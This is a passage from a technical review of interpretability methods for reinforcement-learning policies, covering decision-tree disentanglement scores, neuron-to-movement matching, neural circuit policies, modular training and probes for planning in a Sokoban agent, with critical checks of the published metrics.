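Step 4 works in reverse, inferring the path from the neuron's response. Suppose the response averages 0.7 on path 4 and −0.2 on path 2. A response of 0.68 then suggests path 4. But if the response also averages 0.7 on path 5, the classifier can't tell paths 4 and 5 apart and will often choose the wrong one.

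The trees for the four neurons have 2, 4, 4 and 5 paths, which gives 15 factors. Some factors overlap. For example, another neuron's path "ω above 0.33" holds whenever path 3, 4 or 5 does. Wang and colleagues adjust their disentanglement scores for such overlaps. Larger networks produce more factors, so for a policy with 128 neurons in the chosen layer, they proposed building the factors from ten combinations of neurons, which preserved 82 percent of the variance in the responses.

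### A gait neuron and a failure neuron

Wang and colleagues examined ten neurons of an NCP on HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner. One neuron's response rose and fell with the gait. Its tree used the angle of the back thigh and the velocity of the front shin to separate the stance phase, when a foot is on the ground, from flight, and further branches covered lift-off and touchdown. Another neuron's response peaked when the robot began to flip forward or tripped because a foot landed too early. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring such neurons to detect failures.

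The interpretation of the second neuron is doubtful. Every leaf of these trees had to contain at least 10 percent of the data, so a strategy rarer than that could not get a path of its own. The actual shares were higher still, and the rewards that Wang and colleagues report make it possible to work them out. One step after the neuron signals a trip, the average reward is 5.405, against 6.235 after all other steps. Four steps after, the averages are 6.730 and 5.813. The overall average should be the same in both cases, so the share p of steps that count as trips must satisfy:

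5.405p + 6.235(1 − p) = 6.730p + 5.813(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.24, and the same calculation for the flip gives 0.38. A robot that runs well can't be flipping over in more than a third of its steps, so most of the steps on that path must be ordinary running. An alarm based on this neuron would often go off during ordinary running.

### Matching neurons to movements by frequency

*Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022) starts with measurable quantities of a robot's movement, such as speed, height and turning rate, then looks for one neuron to match each. The method assumes that the neuron responsible for a movement fluctuates at the same frequencies as the movement.

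To find it, they cut each recorded signal into overlapping windows of 64 time steps and compute how strong each frequency is in each window. They then add up the differences between a neuron's frequencies and the movement's, and choose the neuron with the smallest average difference over five rollouts. Next they need to know whether raising the neuron's output will increase or decrease the movement. For this they take the average phase difference p between the two signals at the dominant frequency:

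ρ = 1 − 2|p|/π

The value is 1 if the signals rise together, −1 if one rises as the other falls, and 0 if they are a quarter of a cycle apart. The robot is steered by fixing the neuron's output at ρ times a strength usually chosen by trial.

Activating the matched neurons produced behaviours the robots hadn't been trained to perform. Cassie, a two-legged robot trained in simulation only to move forward, did a backflip when Li and colleagues activated the neurons matched to height, pitch and knee force. In a driving simulator, one policy reached its destination in 75 percent of test runs on its own. When a person could trigger the matched neurons at difficult moments, the success rate was 95 percent, with human input on an average of only 2.55 steps per run. These results show that the neurons influence the movements, which a tree fitted to recorded responses can't show. The higher success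 rate doesn't measure how well anyone understood the policy, because the person decided when to act.

Policy Dissection mostly avoids the problem of unnamed strategies, because people write the list of movements that it matches to neurons. It also returns a neuron for every movement, even if the best match is poor. Running may be particularly hard. If the thighs, shins and body height all oscillate once per stride, frequency alone will barely distinguish the neurons that control them.

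### What the trees leave out

The tree method can produce rules for strategies that nobody had thought of, but the pool of factors it produces depends on the network under test. When Wang and colleagues compare two networks, they therefore score each against a different pool. If no neuron responds to a strategy, the pool contains no factor for it, and the omission doesn't lower the network's score. The pool can also contain near duplicates. In a pendulum policy of another type, the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC), the trees for two of the four neurons split the states at θ = −0.03 and θ = −0.05, which is almost the same rule.

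The rules can use only the state variables that people supply. The driving policy's rules had six, including speed, road curvature and distance from the lane centre. If a neuron responded to shadows on the road, its tree could describe this only through whichever of the six correlated with shadows. One driving neuron produced a tree with no branches. It might have been responding to something missing from the list, but removing it did not affect the driving, so it was probably idle.

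Each rule also describes only a single instant. Path 5 in the pendulum table covers both the first weak swing and the last strong one, and no path describes the alternation that makes these swings a rocking motion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest writing rules in temporal logic, which can express the order of events.

Yasui and colleagues recorded 5,000 steps of a HalfCheetah policy, grouped similar states into clusters, and counted the transitions between clusters. They chose the number of clusters that made the next cluster most predictable from the current one, as measured by conditional entropy. This produced ten phases, such as flying with the legs extended or landing on the front leg. Nine of them each had one successor that followed more than 70 percent of the time. From the tenth, the robot returned directly to the start of the cycle 276 of 546 times and went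 through a longer sequence with an additional landing 244 times, a split that a list of single-step rules would not show.

Their entropy measure has a loophole. If the robot stays in its current cluster 99 percent of the time, the next cluster is easy to predict, and with two such clusters the entropy is only 0.08 bits. A ten-phase cycle in which the next phase is 90 percent certain has an entropy of at least 0.47 bits, so the measure prefers the uninformative division. The group's follow-up, *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matuki and Sato, 2026), reports that the method failed to find consistent phases for two other simulated robots, Ant and Walker2D. It adds actions and next states to the clustering and replaces entropy with a score that penalises staying put:

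C = Σᵢ wᵢ (1 − Pᵢᵢ) maxⱼ Pᵢⱼ, with j ≠ i

Here wᵢ is the share of steps spent in phase i, Pᵢᵢ the probability of staying in it, and Pᵢⱼ the probability of moving to phase j. The score rose from 0.174 to 0.462 on Ant and from 0.007 to 0.023 on Walker2D. Some of this gain arises because the new method uses C to choose the number of phases. C also gives long phases low scores. A phase that lasts ten steps on average contributes only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per unit of weight, even if it always leads to the same next phase. Walker2D's low score may therefore reflect long phases rather than an irregular order.

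Clusters of behaviour are useful for scoring neurons because they are defined independently of those neurons, but this also means they can't show that the network represents the phases. Yasui and colleagues describe the phases as something the policy has acquired internally. Their evidence, however, comes from the robot's states and actions, and any robot that runs with a regular gait will pass through phases, whether or not its network represents them.

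Clusters of behaviour still need to be described after they are found. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to compress sequences of states and actions into a set of discrete codes, clustered the codes into behaviours, and described each cluster. Some descriptions are specific, such as preparing to jump with the hind legs in HalfCheetah. But in the submarine game Seaquest, two different clusters received the same label, "Exploration Variety". Either the method separated behaviours that people can't tell apart in words, or the clusters don't correspond to distinct behaviours.

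### Can people read the rules back from the neurons?

Wang and colleagues report two checks on the rules that their classifiers predict from neuron responses. The first, decision path accuracy, is the share of a predicted path's conditions that the true state satisfies, averaged over time steps and neurons. Suppose the classifier predicts path 4 from the pendulum table, which requires ω above 0.44, θ above −1.31 and θ at most 1.44. If the rod is actually at θ = 2 with ω = 0.6, the state meets the first two conditions but not the third, so the accuracy for that step is 0.67.

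The other check, logic conflict, joins the rules predicted from all neurons at the same moment and measures how often they contradict each other. If one neuron's rule requires θ to be at most −0.07 and another's requires it to be above 1.66, no state can satisfy both. The ranges across six types of network were:

| Task | Decision path accuracy | Logic conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.24 to 0.47 | 0.16 to 0.51 |
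| HalfCheetah | 0.48 to 0.59 | 0.10 to 0.22 |
| Driving | 0.52 to 0.62 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

These accuracies are low. Guessing at random at each branch of the tree would satisfy about half the conditions, because exactly one of the two options at each branch is true. All six networks scored below this level on the pendulum. Either the classifiers did worse than guessing, or the calculation was stricter than the published description. If the whole path had to be right, for instance, a random guess among five paths would succeed only 20 percent of the time, and all six networks did better than that.

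Wang and colleagues suggest that logic conflict may arise because the neurons have learned incompatible strategies or because the translation from response to rule is faulty. Only faulty translation can produce a contradiction directly, because the paths that the trees assign to the true state all hold for that state and so cannot contradict each other. A conflict therefore means that the classifier has chosen at least one wrong path, perhaps because the neuron responds the same way on several paths.

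Rules can be wrong even when they don't conflict, because several neurons can be wrong in the same way. On the pendulum, the CfC had the lowest conflict, 0.16, but its accuracy was only 0.25. Wang and colleagues attribute the low conflict to the CfC's heavily overlapping paths. The level of conflict also depends on how they build the trees. For the NCP, it varied between 0.11 and 0.32 as they changed the pruning and the minimum leaf size.

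These errors matter for interpreting a running robot from its neurons alone, but they don't affect the pooled factors, because Wang and colleagues use the true state to assign each recorded step to its paths.

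## Does each neuron stand for one strategy?

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that a policy is easier to interpret when each neuron captures one type of strategy. On the pendulum, for example, one neuron might respond only while the policy swings the rod up and another only while it balances the rod. An engineer could then tell what the policy was doing by checking which neuron was active. Neurons in trained networks rarely separate strategies this clearly, and Wang and colleagues propose three scores for how closely a network matches this ideal. All three treat the paths in the neurons' decision trees as the strategies. Neuron-response variance uses only the paths in each neuron's own tree, while the mutual information gap and modularity use the paths pooled from all neurons.

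In a one-to-one match, each neuron responds to only one strategy and each strategy has only one neuron. A network can meet either condition without the other, so it matters which one a score measures.

### Neuron-response variance

The simplest score measures how steady a neuron's response is while the state stays on one path:

variance = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/Kᵢ) Σₖ Var(zᵢ / Zᵢ during path k)

Here n is the number of neurons, Kᵢ the number of paths in neuron i's tree, zᵢ the neuron's response, and Zᵢ a constant that puts all neurons on the same scale. In practice, Wang and colleagues sort the responses into N bins and use the bin number divided by N. Lower values are better.

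Suppose there are ten bins and a neuron's tree has two paths. During the first path, the response falls equally often into bins 6, 7 and 8, so the values are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and their variance is 0.0067. During the second, it falls equally often into bins 1 and 5, so the variance is 0.04. The neuron's score is the unweighted average of the two variances, 0.023, even if the first path lasts ten times as long as the second. A neuron whose response was spread evenly across all ten bins on every path would score about 0.083.

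The score depends partly on how finely the tree divides the states. The splits in a regression tree are chosen to reduce the squared error of its predictions, which is almost the same spread that the score measures. In *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations*, a longer version of the same study, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) recomputed the scores with different tree settings. For the same fully connected pendulum networks, the variance was 0.033 when every leaf had to hold at least 20 percent of the data and 0.015 when the minimum was 1 percent.

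The variance also doesn't measure whether a neuron responds differently on different paths. If a neuron stays near the middle of its range during both swinging and balancing, apart from a few spikes, its variance is low on both paths, even though nobody could tell from its response which of the two the policy was doing.

### The mutual information gap

The second score, the mutual information gap, compares neurons with each other. Researchers who study image models introduced it in 2018. For each strategy, it takes the neuron that carries the most information about the strategy and subtracts the information carried by the runner-up:

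gap = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z_best; Pₖ) − I(z_second; Pₖ)] / H(Pₖ)

K is the number of strategies in the pool, Pₖ is a yes-or-no variable for whether path k currently holds, I is mutual information, and H is entropy. Dividing by entropy puts common and rare strategies on the same scale from 0 to 1.

For a strategy with an entropy of 1 bit, the gap is 0.5 if the most informative neuron carries 0.8 bits about the strategy and the second carries 0.3. If both carry 0.8 bits, the gap is 0, so no single neuron stands for the strategy.

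### Correcting for strategies that overlap

Tree paths often overlap, which makes this simple version unfair. On the pendulum, a neuron that tracks only the direction of turning carries some information about every path that requires turning in the positive direction. The simple gap would penalize the network for this, even though the neuron tracks a single thing.

Wang and colleagues correct for this with interaction information. Let Pₘ be the strategy that the second neuron matches best. The interaction information is the part of the neuron's information about strategy k that disappears once one knows whether Pₘ holds:

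I(z; Pₖ; Pₘ) = I(z; Pₖ) − I(z; Pₖ | Pₘ)

They subtract the information that comes from the overlap before comparing the neurons. If the overlap accounts for 0.2 of the second neuron's 0.3 bits, 0.1 remains, and the gap rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

The published formula lacks the brackets that this calculation needs. As printed, it subtracts the 0.2 as a further penalty and gives 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.3. The derivation in the longer version shows that the correction should reduce the second neuron's share, so the missing brackets are probably a misprint.

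A larger problem is that the reported scores don't use the exact correction. Wang and colleagues consider the necessary conditional distribution "normally inaccessible" and replace the corrected term with a lower bound:

I(z; Pₖ | Pₘ) ≥ max(0, I(z; Pₖ) − I(Pₖ; Pₘ))

Since the formula subtracts this term, a value that is too small makes the gap too large. Suppose the two strategies share 0.25 bits. The bound is then 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05, and the gap is 0.75 instead of 0.7. If they share 0.3 bits or more, the bound is zero and the gap is 0.8. The gap computed with the bound is never smaller than the exact gap or the uncorrected gap. The bound may also be unnecessary, since it should be possible to estimate the exact term by counting. The recordings contain each neuron's response and the true path at every step.

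The correction also removes the penalty in the case the gap was designed for. Suppose two neurons are identical and both match the same strategy best, so that Pₘ and Pₖ are the same variable. The second neuron then adds no information once we know whether the strategy holds, so the corrected term is zero. The lower bound is also zero, because no neuron can carry more information about a strategy than the strategy's entropy. Two identical neurons that each carry one full bit about the strategy therefore get a gap of 1, where the original formula gives 0. The effect is similar for near duplicates, such as the two CfC neurons with almost identical rules.

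The corrected gap penalises neurons that mainly encode one strategy but also carry information about another, unless overlap explains the extra information. Even with the missing brackets restored, it doesn't penalise a network for using several neurons for one strategy.

### Modularity

A neuron can encode more than one strategy even when the gap is perfect. Suppose neuron A has four levels of response, which reveal both whether the rod is turning clockwise and whether it is in the upper half of its circle. If these are independent and each has 1 bit of entropy, A carries 1 bit about each. If the only other neuron, B, never responds to anything, the gap is 1 for both strategies, even though A encodes both. This is a counterexample to Wang and colleagues' claim that a neuron correlated with several factors will have a lower gap than a neuron correlated with only one.

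*Disentanglement and Compositionality of Letter Identity and Letter Position* (2024), a study of image models, distinguishes the mutual information gap from an alternative, the mutual information ratio. The gap is high if each factor has a single neuron that encodes it. The ratio is high if each neuron responds to a single factor, even when several neurons respond to the same one.

Modularity, the third score, also starts from the neuron. Wang and colleagues adapted it from Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*:

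modularity = (1/n) Σᵢ [1 − Σₖ Cᵢₖ² / ((K − 1) Bᵢ²)]

Bᵢ is neuron i's information about the strategy it matches best, and Cᵢₖ is its corrected information about each of the other K − 1 strategies. Neuron A above has B = 1 and C = 1 with two strategies in the pool, so it scores 1 − 1/1 = 0, the worst possible score. Here too, the lower bound can raise the score but never lower it, because it never increases any Cᵢₖ.

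When there are many strategies, dividing by K − 1 gives almost every neuron a high score. In the pendulum example with 15 strategies, a neuron that carries 0.8 bits about each of two strategies scores 1 − 1/14, or 0.93. The same neuron would score 0.98 in the fully connected networks on HalfCheetah, which have about 57 strategies in their pool. A network whose trees have more paths can therefore get a higher modularity for the same amount of mixing.

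Multiplying the shortfall from 1 by K − 1 undoes this dilution. On HalfCheetah, the LSTM networks scored 0.960 with about 56 strategies, which gives 0.040 × 55 = 2.2. The average LSTM neuron was therefore as mixed as a neuron that encodes its main strategy and about two others equally strongly. The NCPs scored 0.979 with about 39 strategies, which gives 0.021 × 38 = 0.8. On this scale, the LSTM neurons were almost three times as mixed as the NCP neurons, although the published scores differ by only 0.019.

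Modularity doesn't measure how much a neuron encodes, so a neuron with 0.05 bits of information about one strategy and none about the others scores a perfect 1. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of such metrics, found that modularity can be high even when the representation provides very little information about the factors. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) similarly cites evidence that early metrics centred on modularity overestimated disentanglement. If a neuron carries no information, the modularity formula divides zero by zero. The gap formula also divides zero by zero for a tree with no branches, because the tree's single path always holds and has zero entropy. One neuron in the driving NCP had such a tree.

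Researchers also disagree about whether the gap measures something desirable. Ridgeway and Mozer argue that having one neuron per factor makes a representation easier to interpret but shouldn't be part of the definition of disentanglement, partly because forcing it can make the representation less useful. For example, Gymnasium supplies the pendulum's angle as two numbers, its cosine and sine, because a single number would jump from π to −π as the rod passed the bottom. *Measuring Disentanglement* adds that one neuron per factor is a sensible aim only if the factors are atomic, meaning they can't be divided further. Tree paths often aren't atomic, since a path such as "turning in the positive direction, in the upper half" combines a velocity with an angle.

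### Neural circuit policies

Wang and colleagues used the three scores to compare six types of network, and the neural circuit policy (NCP) usually scored best. NCPs are small recurrent networks loosely modelled on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. They have four layers: sensory neurons receive the input, interneurons process it, command neurons connect to themselves and each other, and motor neurons produce the action.

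The wiring is sparse. In the pendulum version, each of the 3 sensory neurons connects to 4 of the 10 interneurons, and each interneuron to 3 of the 4 command neurons. The neurons also change continuously over time, according to the equation

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f] x + f A

where x is the neuron's state, τ and A are constants, and f is a learned function of the inputs and of the network's current state. The input affects both where the neuron settles and how fast it gets there. With τ = 1 and A = 1, an f of 0 makes the state decay to 0 with a time constant of 1. An f of 3 makes it approach 0.75 with a time constant of 0.25, which is four times as fast.

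Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, reported that 19 such neurons with 253 connections could steer a car using 32 values extracted from camera images. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani claimed that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". The later trees don't fully support this claim. The tree for the idle driving neuron contained no rule, and many others only approximated their neurons' responses.

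Hasani and Daniela Rus co-wrote both the 2020 paper and the study that introduced the scores, so the comparison was not an independent test of NCPs. But they also helped develop the CfC, which ranked near the bottom on several scores.

### Six architectures on three tasks

The other five types were a fully connected network, two standard recurrent networks with memory (GRU and LSTM), and two continuous-time networks (ODE-RNN and CfC). Wang and colleagues scored one small layer in each, with 4 neurons for the pendulum, 10 for HalfCheetah and 8 for driving. To make the comparison fairer, they gave every type except the NCP an extra layer the size of the NCP's interneuron layer. They trained each type with five random seeds for the pendulum and HalfCheetah. For driving, they report a single set of results with no measure of spread.

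The mutual information gaps were as follows, with standard deviations across seeds where available:

| Network | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.301 ± 0.025 | 0.182 ± 0.013 | 0.135 |
| GRU | 0.276 ± 0.062 | 0.183 ± 0.022 | 0.161 |
| LSTM | 0.230 ± 0.024 | 0.145 ± 0.025 | 0.195 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.306 ± 0.041 | 0.188 ± 0.029 | 0.159 |
| CfC | 0.289 ± 0.111 | 0.160 ± 0.019 | 0.139 |
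| NCP | 0.365 ± 0.052 | 0.216 ± 0.042 | 0.390 |

The NCP has the largest gap on every task. On HalfCheetah its lead over the ODE-RNN is only 0.028, less than the standard deviation of either, so five seeds aren't enough to tell which is better. In driving its gap is twice the next-highest network's, which probably isn't chance, although the comparison uses only one network of each type.

Even the best networks are far from having one neuron per strategy. An average gap of 0.216 means that the best neuron leads the runner-up by about a fifth of the strategy's entropy, and the gap would be smaller without the generous correction.

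The other two scores give a less uniform picture:

| Network | Variance, pendulum | Variance, HalfCheetah | Variance, driving | Modularity, pendulum | Modularity, HalfCheetah | Modularity, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.941 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
| GRU | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.910 | 0.971 | 0.980 |
| LSTM | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.936 | 0.960 | 0.985 |
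| ODE-RNN | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.938 | 0.970 | 0.977 |
| CfC | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.907 | 0.963 | 0.968 |
| NCP | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.977 |

The LSTM has the lowest variance on the pendulum and practically ties with the NCP on HalfCheetah. In driving, both the LSTM and the GRU are more modular than the NCP. The scores can also diverge, as on HalfCheetah, where the LSTM has almost the lowest variance but the smallest gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that its neurons respond steadily on each path, but that the path can't be identified from the response.

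Some rankings depend on how the trees are built. When every leaf must hold at least 20 percent of the pendulum data, the fully connected network has a larger gap than the NCP, 0.380 against 0.343. The NCP falls to fourth place on modularity both with these large leaves and with the lightest pruning. Wang and colleagues concede that modularity is less robust than the other metrics. They also report two different modularity values for the GRU on the pendulum with the same tree settings: 0.910 in the main results and 0.955 in the robustness check, where it ties with the NCP.

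Differences in skill also complicate the comparison. On HalfCheetah, the NCPs earned the highest average return, 5,823, with a standard deviation of 513. The other types averaged between 3,472 and 5,195, with standard deviations between 1,449 and 2,459, so some of those runs must have learned the task poorly. A robot with a steady gait may well have neurons that simple rules can describe, whatever its network's architecture. Skill doesn't explain the pendulum result, though, because the NCPs had the second-lowest return there and still had the largest gap.

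If the NCP's advantage is real, its sparse wiring may be the cause. The CfC, a related continuous-time network without the sparse wiring, had a smaller gap on every task. Nobody has tested this directly by varying the wiring and the neuron equation separately and computing these scores.

The scores also give every neuron equal weight, regardless of how much it affects the driving. Wang and colleagues removed the eight neurons of the driving NCP one at a time. Removing any one of five neurons made the car crash after covering at most 29 percent of the route. Removing any one of the other three left performance at 97 percent or more. Two of those three mostly tracked the car's speed, which the policy apparently didn't need to keep the car in its lane. A neuron like this can have simple rules and good scores without helping to explain the steering.

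The scores also don't reflect how many neurons a person would have to read. Wang and colleagues applied them to a Decision Transformer, a much larger type of network, that had learned HalfCheetah and earned a return of about 10,000. The 128 neurons they examined had a variance of 0.007 and a modularity of 0.981, both slightly better than the ten-neuron NCP's, but the gap was lower, at 0.167. The transformer is thus at least as interpretable as the NCP by two of the three scores, even though Wang and colleagues note that reading the rules takes much more mental effort with so many neurons.

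### Do the scores track readability?

Wang and colleagues conclude that disentanglement is "highly indicative of explanation quality". They measure explanation quality without human readers, except in a questionnaire with ten people. Their benchmark counts the paths per neuron, the conditions per path, and the new concepts, which they take to be the different symbols in the rules. An earlier study with human participants had linked such counts to response time and satisfaction.

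All three counts come from the same trees as the scores, so some agreement between them is built in. The robustness check raised the minimum leaf size from 1 to 20 percent, which can only make the trees simpler. The gap rose for five of the six network types, for instance from 0.243 to 0.334 for the CfC, and barely changed for the NCP. Simpler trees went with better scores even though the networks stayed the same. A correlation between the gap and tree size across networks may partly reflect this effect.

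Wang and colleagues measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings and ignores the distances between the values. They set the sign so that 1 means that better disentanglement always goes with smaller explanations. The table gives the range over the three counts:

| Score | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | −0.15 to 0.04 | 0.44 to 0.51 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
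| Gap | 0.43 to 0.51 | 0.42 to 0.50 | 0.66 to 0.77 |
| Modularity | −0.11 to 0.16 | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.26 to 0.31 |

The gap has the highest correlation in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is the number of paths on HalfCheetah, where the correlation is 0.51 for the variance and 0.42 for the gap. Modularity, which comes closest to measuring whether each neuron stands for one strategy, is only weakly related to the size of the explanation.

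The correlations for driving are the highest but also the least certain, because they come from ranking only six networks. If the gap were unrelated to tree size, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.77 would occur by chance about 10 percent of the time, and one at least as far as 0.66 about 18 percent of the time. With six networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to pass the usual 5 percent threshold. The three counts also provide little independent confirmation, because the number of conditions and the number of concepts rank the driving networks in the same order.

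One of the six networks, the ODE-RNN, had also failed to learn the task. It crashed after covering 42 percent of the route, while the others covered at least 92 percent. Without the ODE-RNN, all three correlations for the gap in driving fall to 0.60. With five networks, a correlation at least that far from zero would arise by chance about 35 percent of the time.

The first two tasks had more runs, but the NCP may account for much of the agreement because it has both the largest gap and the smallest trees. In the published HalfCheetah averages for the other five types, the correlation between larger gaps and fewer paths is −0.7, meaning that types with larger gaps tended to have more paths. In driving, the correlation is still 0.60 without the NCP. Averages of five types are weak evidence either way, so the gap may be able to rank ordinary networks by readability, or it may only separate NCPs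 from the rest.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that the alignment improves as tasks become more complex. But the correlations for the gap are nearly identical on the pendulum and HalfCheetah, even though the pendulum has two state variables and HalfCheetah has 17. The apparent improvement comes entirely from the six driving networks.

The gap is therefore a reasonable candidate for measuring how simple a neuron's rules will be. There is much weaker evidence that it measures how well people understand a policy, because the main benchmark did not test that.

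### From single neurons to modules

No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison of architectures. Later researchers have mostly studied units other than single neurons. Yasui and colleagues, for instance, analysed clusters of movement in HalfCheetah. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) measures information across many neurons of a policy. It builds on a method that separates redundant information, which several neurons share, from unique information, which only one neuron has, and synergistic information, which is available only from several neurons together. Its example of synergy is depth perception, which needs both eyes. Wang and colleagues score one neuron at a time, so their scores miss synergy. However, the 2026 study relates its measure to the reward that agents eventually earn, which doesn't test whether people understand the agents.

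Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, analyse groups of neurons because single neurons are too numerous in large networks and rarely meaningful alone. They call a network modular if its weights connect neurons strongly within groups and weakly between them.

They encourage such groups during training. Each neuron has a position on an imaginary plane, and every weight costs the network a penalty that grows with the distance between the neurons it connects:

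penalty = λ Σ log((d − 0.95)|w| + 1)

Here w is the weight and λ sets the penalty's strength. For connections between neighbouring layers, the distance d ranges from 1 for a straight connection to about 1.41 for the longest one. When weights are small, the penalty for the longest connection is therefore about nine times that for a straight one. The algorithm also occasionally swaps neurons within a layer when this lowers the total penalty, and after most of the training it removes the weakest weights and neurons.

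Soligo and colleagues then search for modules with two scores. Isolation is the share of a module's connection strength that stays inside it:

isolation = W_inside / (W_inside + W_crossing)

A module with internal weights adding up to 9 and crossing weights adding up to 1 has an isolation of 0.9. The second score, correlation alignment, compares the modules found in the weights with groups of neurons whose activity rises and falls together. It is 1 when the two groupings are identical and around 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

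The tests used small grid worlds where an agent had to reach a goal past moving obstacles or go to the correct key. The policies had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. As the penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.15, average isolation increased from 0.78 to 0.95 and average alignment from 0.24 to 0.83, over ten networks per environment. These values depend on the search method, which merges modules in whatever way most increases the sum of the two scores. At the lowest penalty, a standard algorithm found modules with an isolation of only 0.53 in the same networks.

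One module controlled movement up and down, another left and right, and in the three-dimensional world a third forward and backward. Soligo and colleagues checked this by disabling one module at a time, setting all its parameters to −50. In one key-finding network, up and down moves fell from 51 percent of all actions to 2 percent when they disabled the up-and-down module. In a network trained with a weaker penalty, disabling the left-and-right module only reduced those moves from 50 to 28 percent, so the functions were less separate.

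This is stronger evidence than a correlation between a neuron and a path, because it shows that the module affects the behaviour. But the strategies were easier to name than those of a running robot, since the list of actions already included the directions.

Soligo and colleagues go further and conclude that the remaining modules keep their decision-making ability, because the share of actions that ended in failure did not rise in the obstacle worlds. Their detailed figures make this doubtful. In the three-dimensional world, disabling one module lengthened the average run from under 3 steps to about 25, which lowers any rate per action. Failures per run rose from 23 to 60 percent. Some of these failures are unavoidable for an agent that can barely move along one axis, so the figures don't show how well the other modules were working.

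At the point where modules appeared, return was 11.4 and 12.5 percent lower in the two obstacle worlds and 0.8 percent lower in the key task. The networks also had 89 to 96.5 percent fewer parameters than those trained without the penalty.

Soligo and colleagues remark that the field lacks formal metrics for interpretability, which makes it hard to compare their method with others. A further experiment, on Pong, shows that their own scores don't solve this problem. The paddle moves along a single axis, and training produced a single sparse module. One such network won every point with 37 parameters, compared with 435 without the penalty and pruning. Its diagram was simple enough to reveal a flaw that other researchers had already found in Pong agents. The policy relied on the position of the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball, so it might fail against a different opponent. Policies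 retrained without that input could still win every point. Isolation is 0 by definition for a network with only one module, so the 37-parameter network gets the lowest possible isolation score even though its diagram made the flaw visible.

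## How can an emergent strategy be confirmed and followed through training?

Soligo and colleagues could see their Pong policy's strategy because its 37 parameters fit in one diagram. Most networks are far too large to read this way, and the return doesn't reveal the strategy either. For example, two pendulum policies that start with the rod hanging at rest could be exact mirror images, with one first pushing the rod left and the other pushing it right. Their returns would be identical because every term in the reward is a square, but their torques would always have opposite signs.

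Researchers can find out what a policy is doing by guessing its strategy and testing the guess inside the network. They can also learn rules from recorded behaviour and compare them across policies or stages of training.

### Probes, F1 scores and baselines

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and pick the answer with the highest sum. A more powerful probe might compute the answer itself from activations that merely copy the input.

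Accuracy alone can mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. In the main experiment described below, a probe predicted, for each square of a board, the direction from which an agent would next step onto it, or NEVER if it would not. The published figures imply that NEVER was correct for roughly 80 percent of squares, so a probe that always answered NEVER would be about 80 percent accurate without predicting any movement.

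Researchers deal with this by using the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the probe is right when it gives an answer) with recall (how many of the true cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all the answers. The probe that answers NEVER every time has an F1 of 0.89 for NEVER and 0 for each of the four directions, so its macro F1 is only 0.18.

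A probe's score also needs a baseline, usually the score of the same kind of probe trained on the raw observation. If the baseline is just as high, the network has added nothing that the probe can detect. Even a score far above the baseline doesn't show that the network uses the information, so researchers also need an intervention.

### Guessing how a Sokoban agent plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board with walls. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

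The agent was a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network with no explicit planner or model of how boxes move. Each of its three layers has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The network updates this memory three times before each move, and each update is called a tick. After 250 million training steps, the agent solved 97.3 percent of unseen test levels.

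Earlier researchers noticed that DRC agents solve more levels when forced to stand still for the first few steps. These "thinking steps" suggest planning, but a collection of learned habits might produce the same effect. Bush and colleagues therefore count an agent as planning only if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates their predicted consequences, and is influenced by those consequences when it acts.

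Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, using two concepts. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either can take the value NEVER. The correct values depend on the agent's future behaviour, so the researchers could fill them in only after each rollout had ended.

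Each probe read only the 32 numbers for one square and had 160 weights. Averaging the published F1 scores over the five answers gives:

| Concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Next push of a box | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

The baseline is weak because one square of the observation shows only whether it holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent, while the network's memory for that square combines information from elsewhere on the board. When the probes received a 3 × 3 patch, the baselines doubled to 0.46 and 0.52, but the probes on the network still reached about 0.90 and 0.94 in the last layer. An untrained network with the same architecture would be a stricter control, since it also mixes information between squares.

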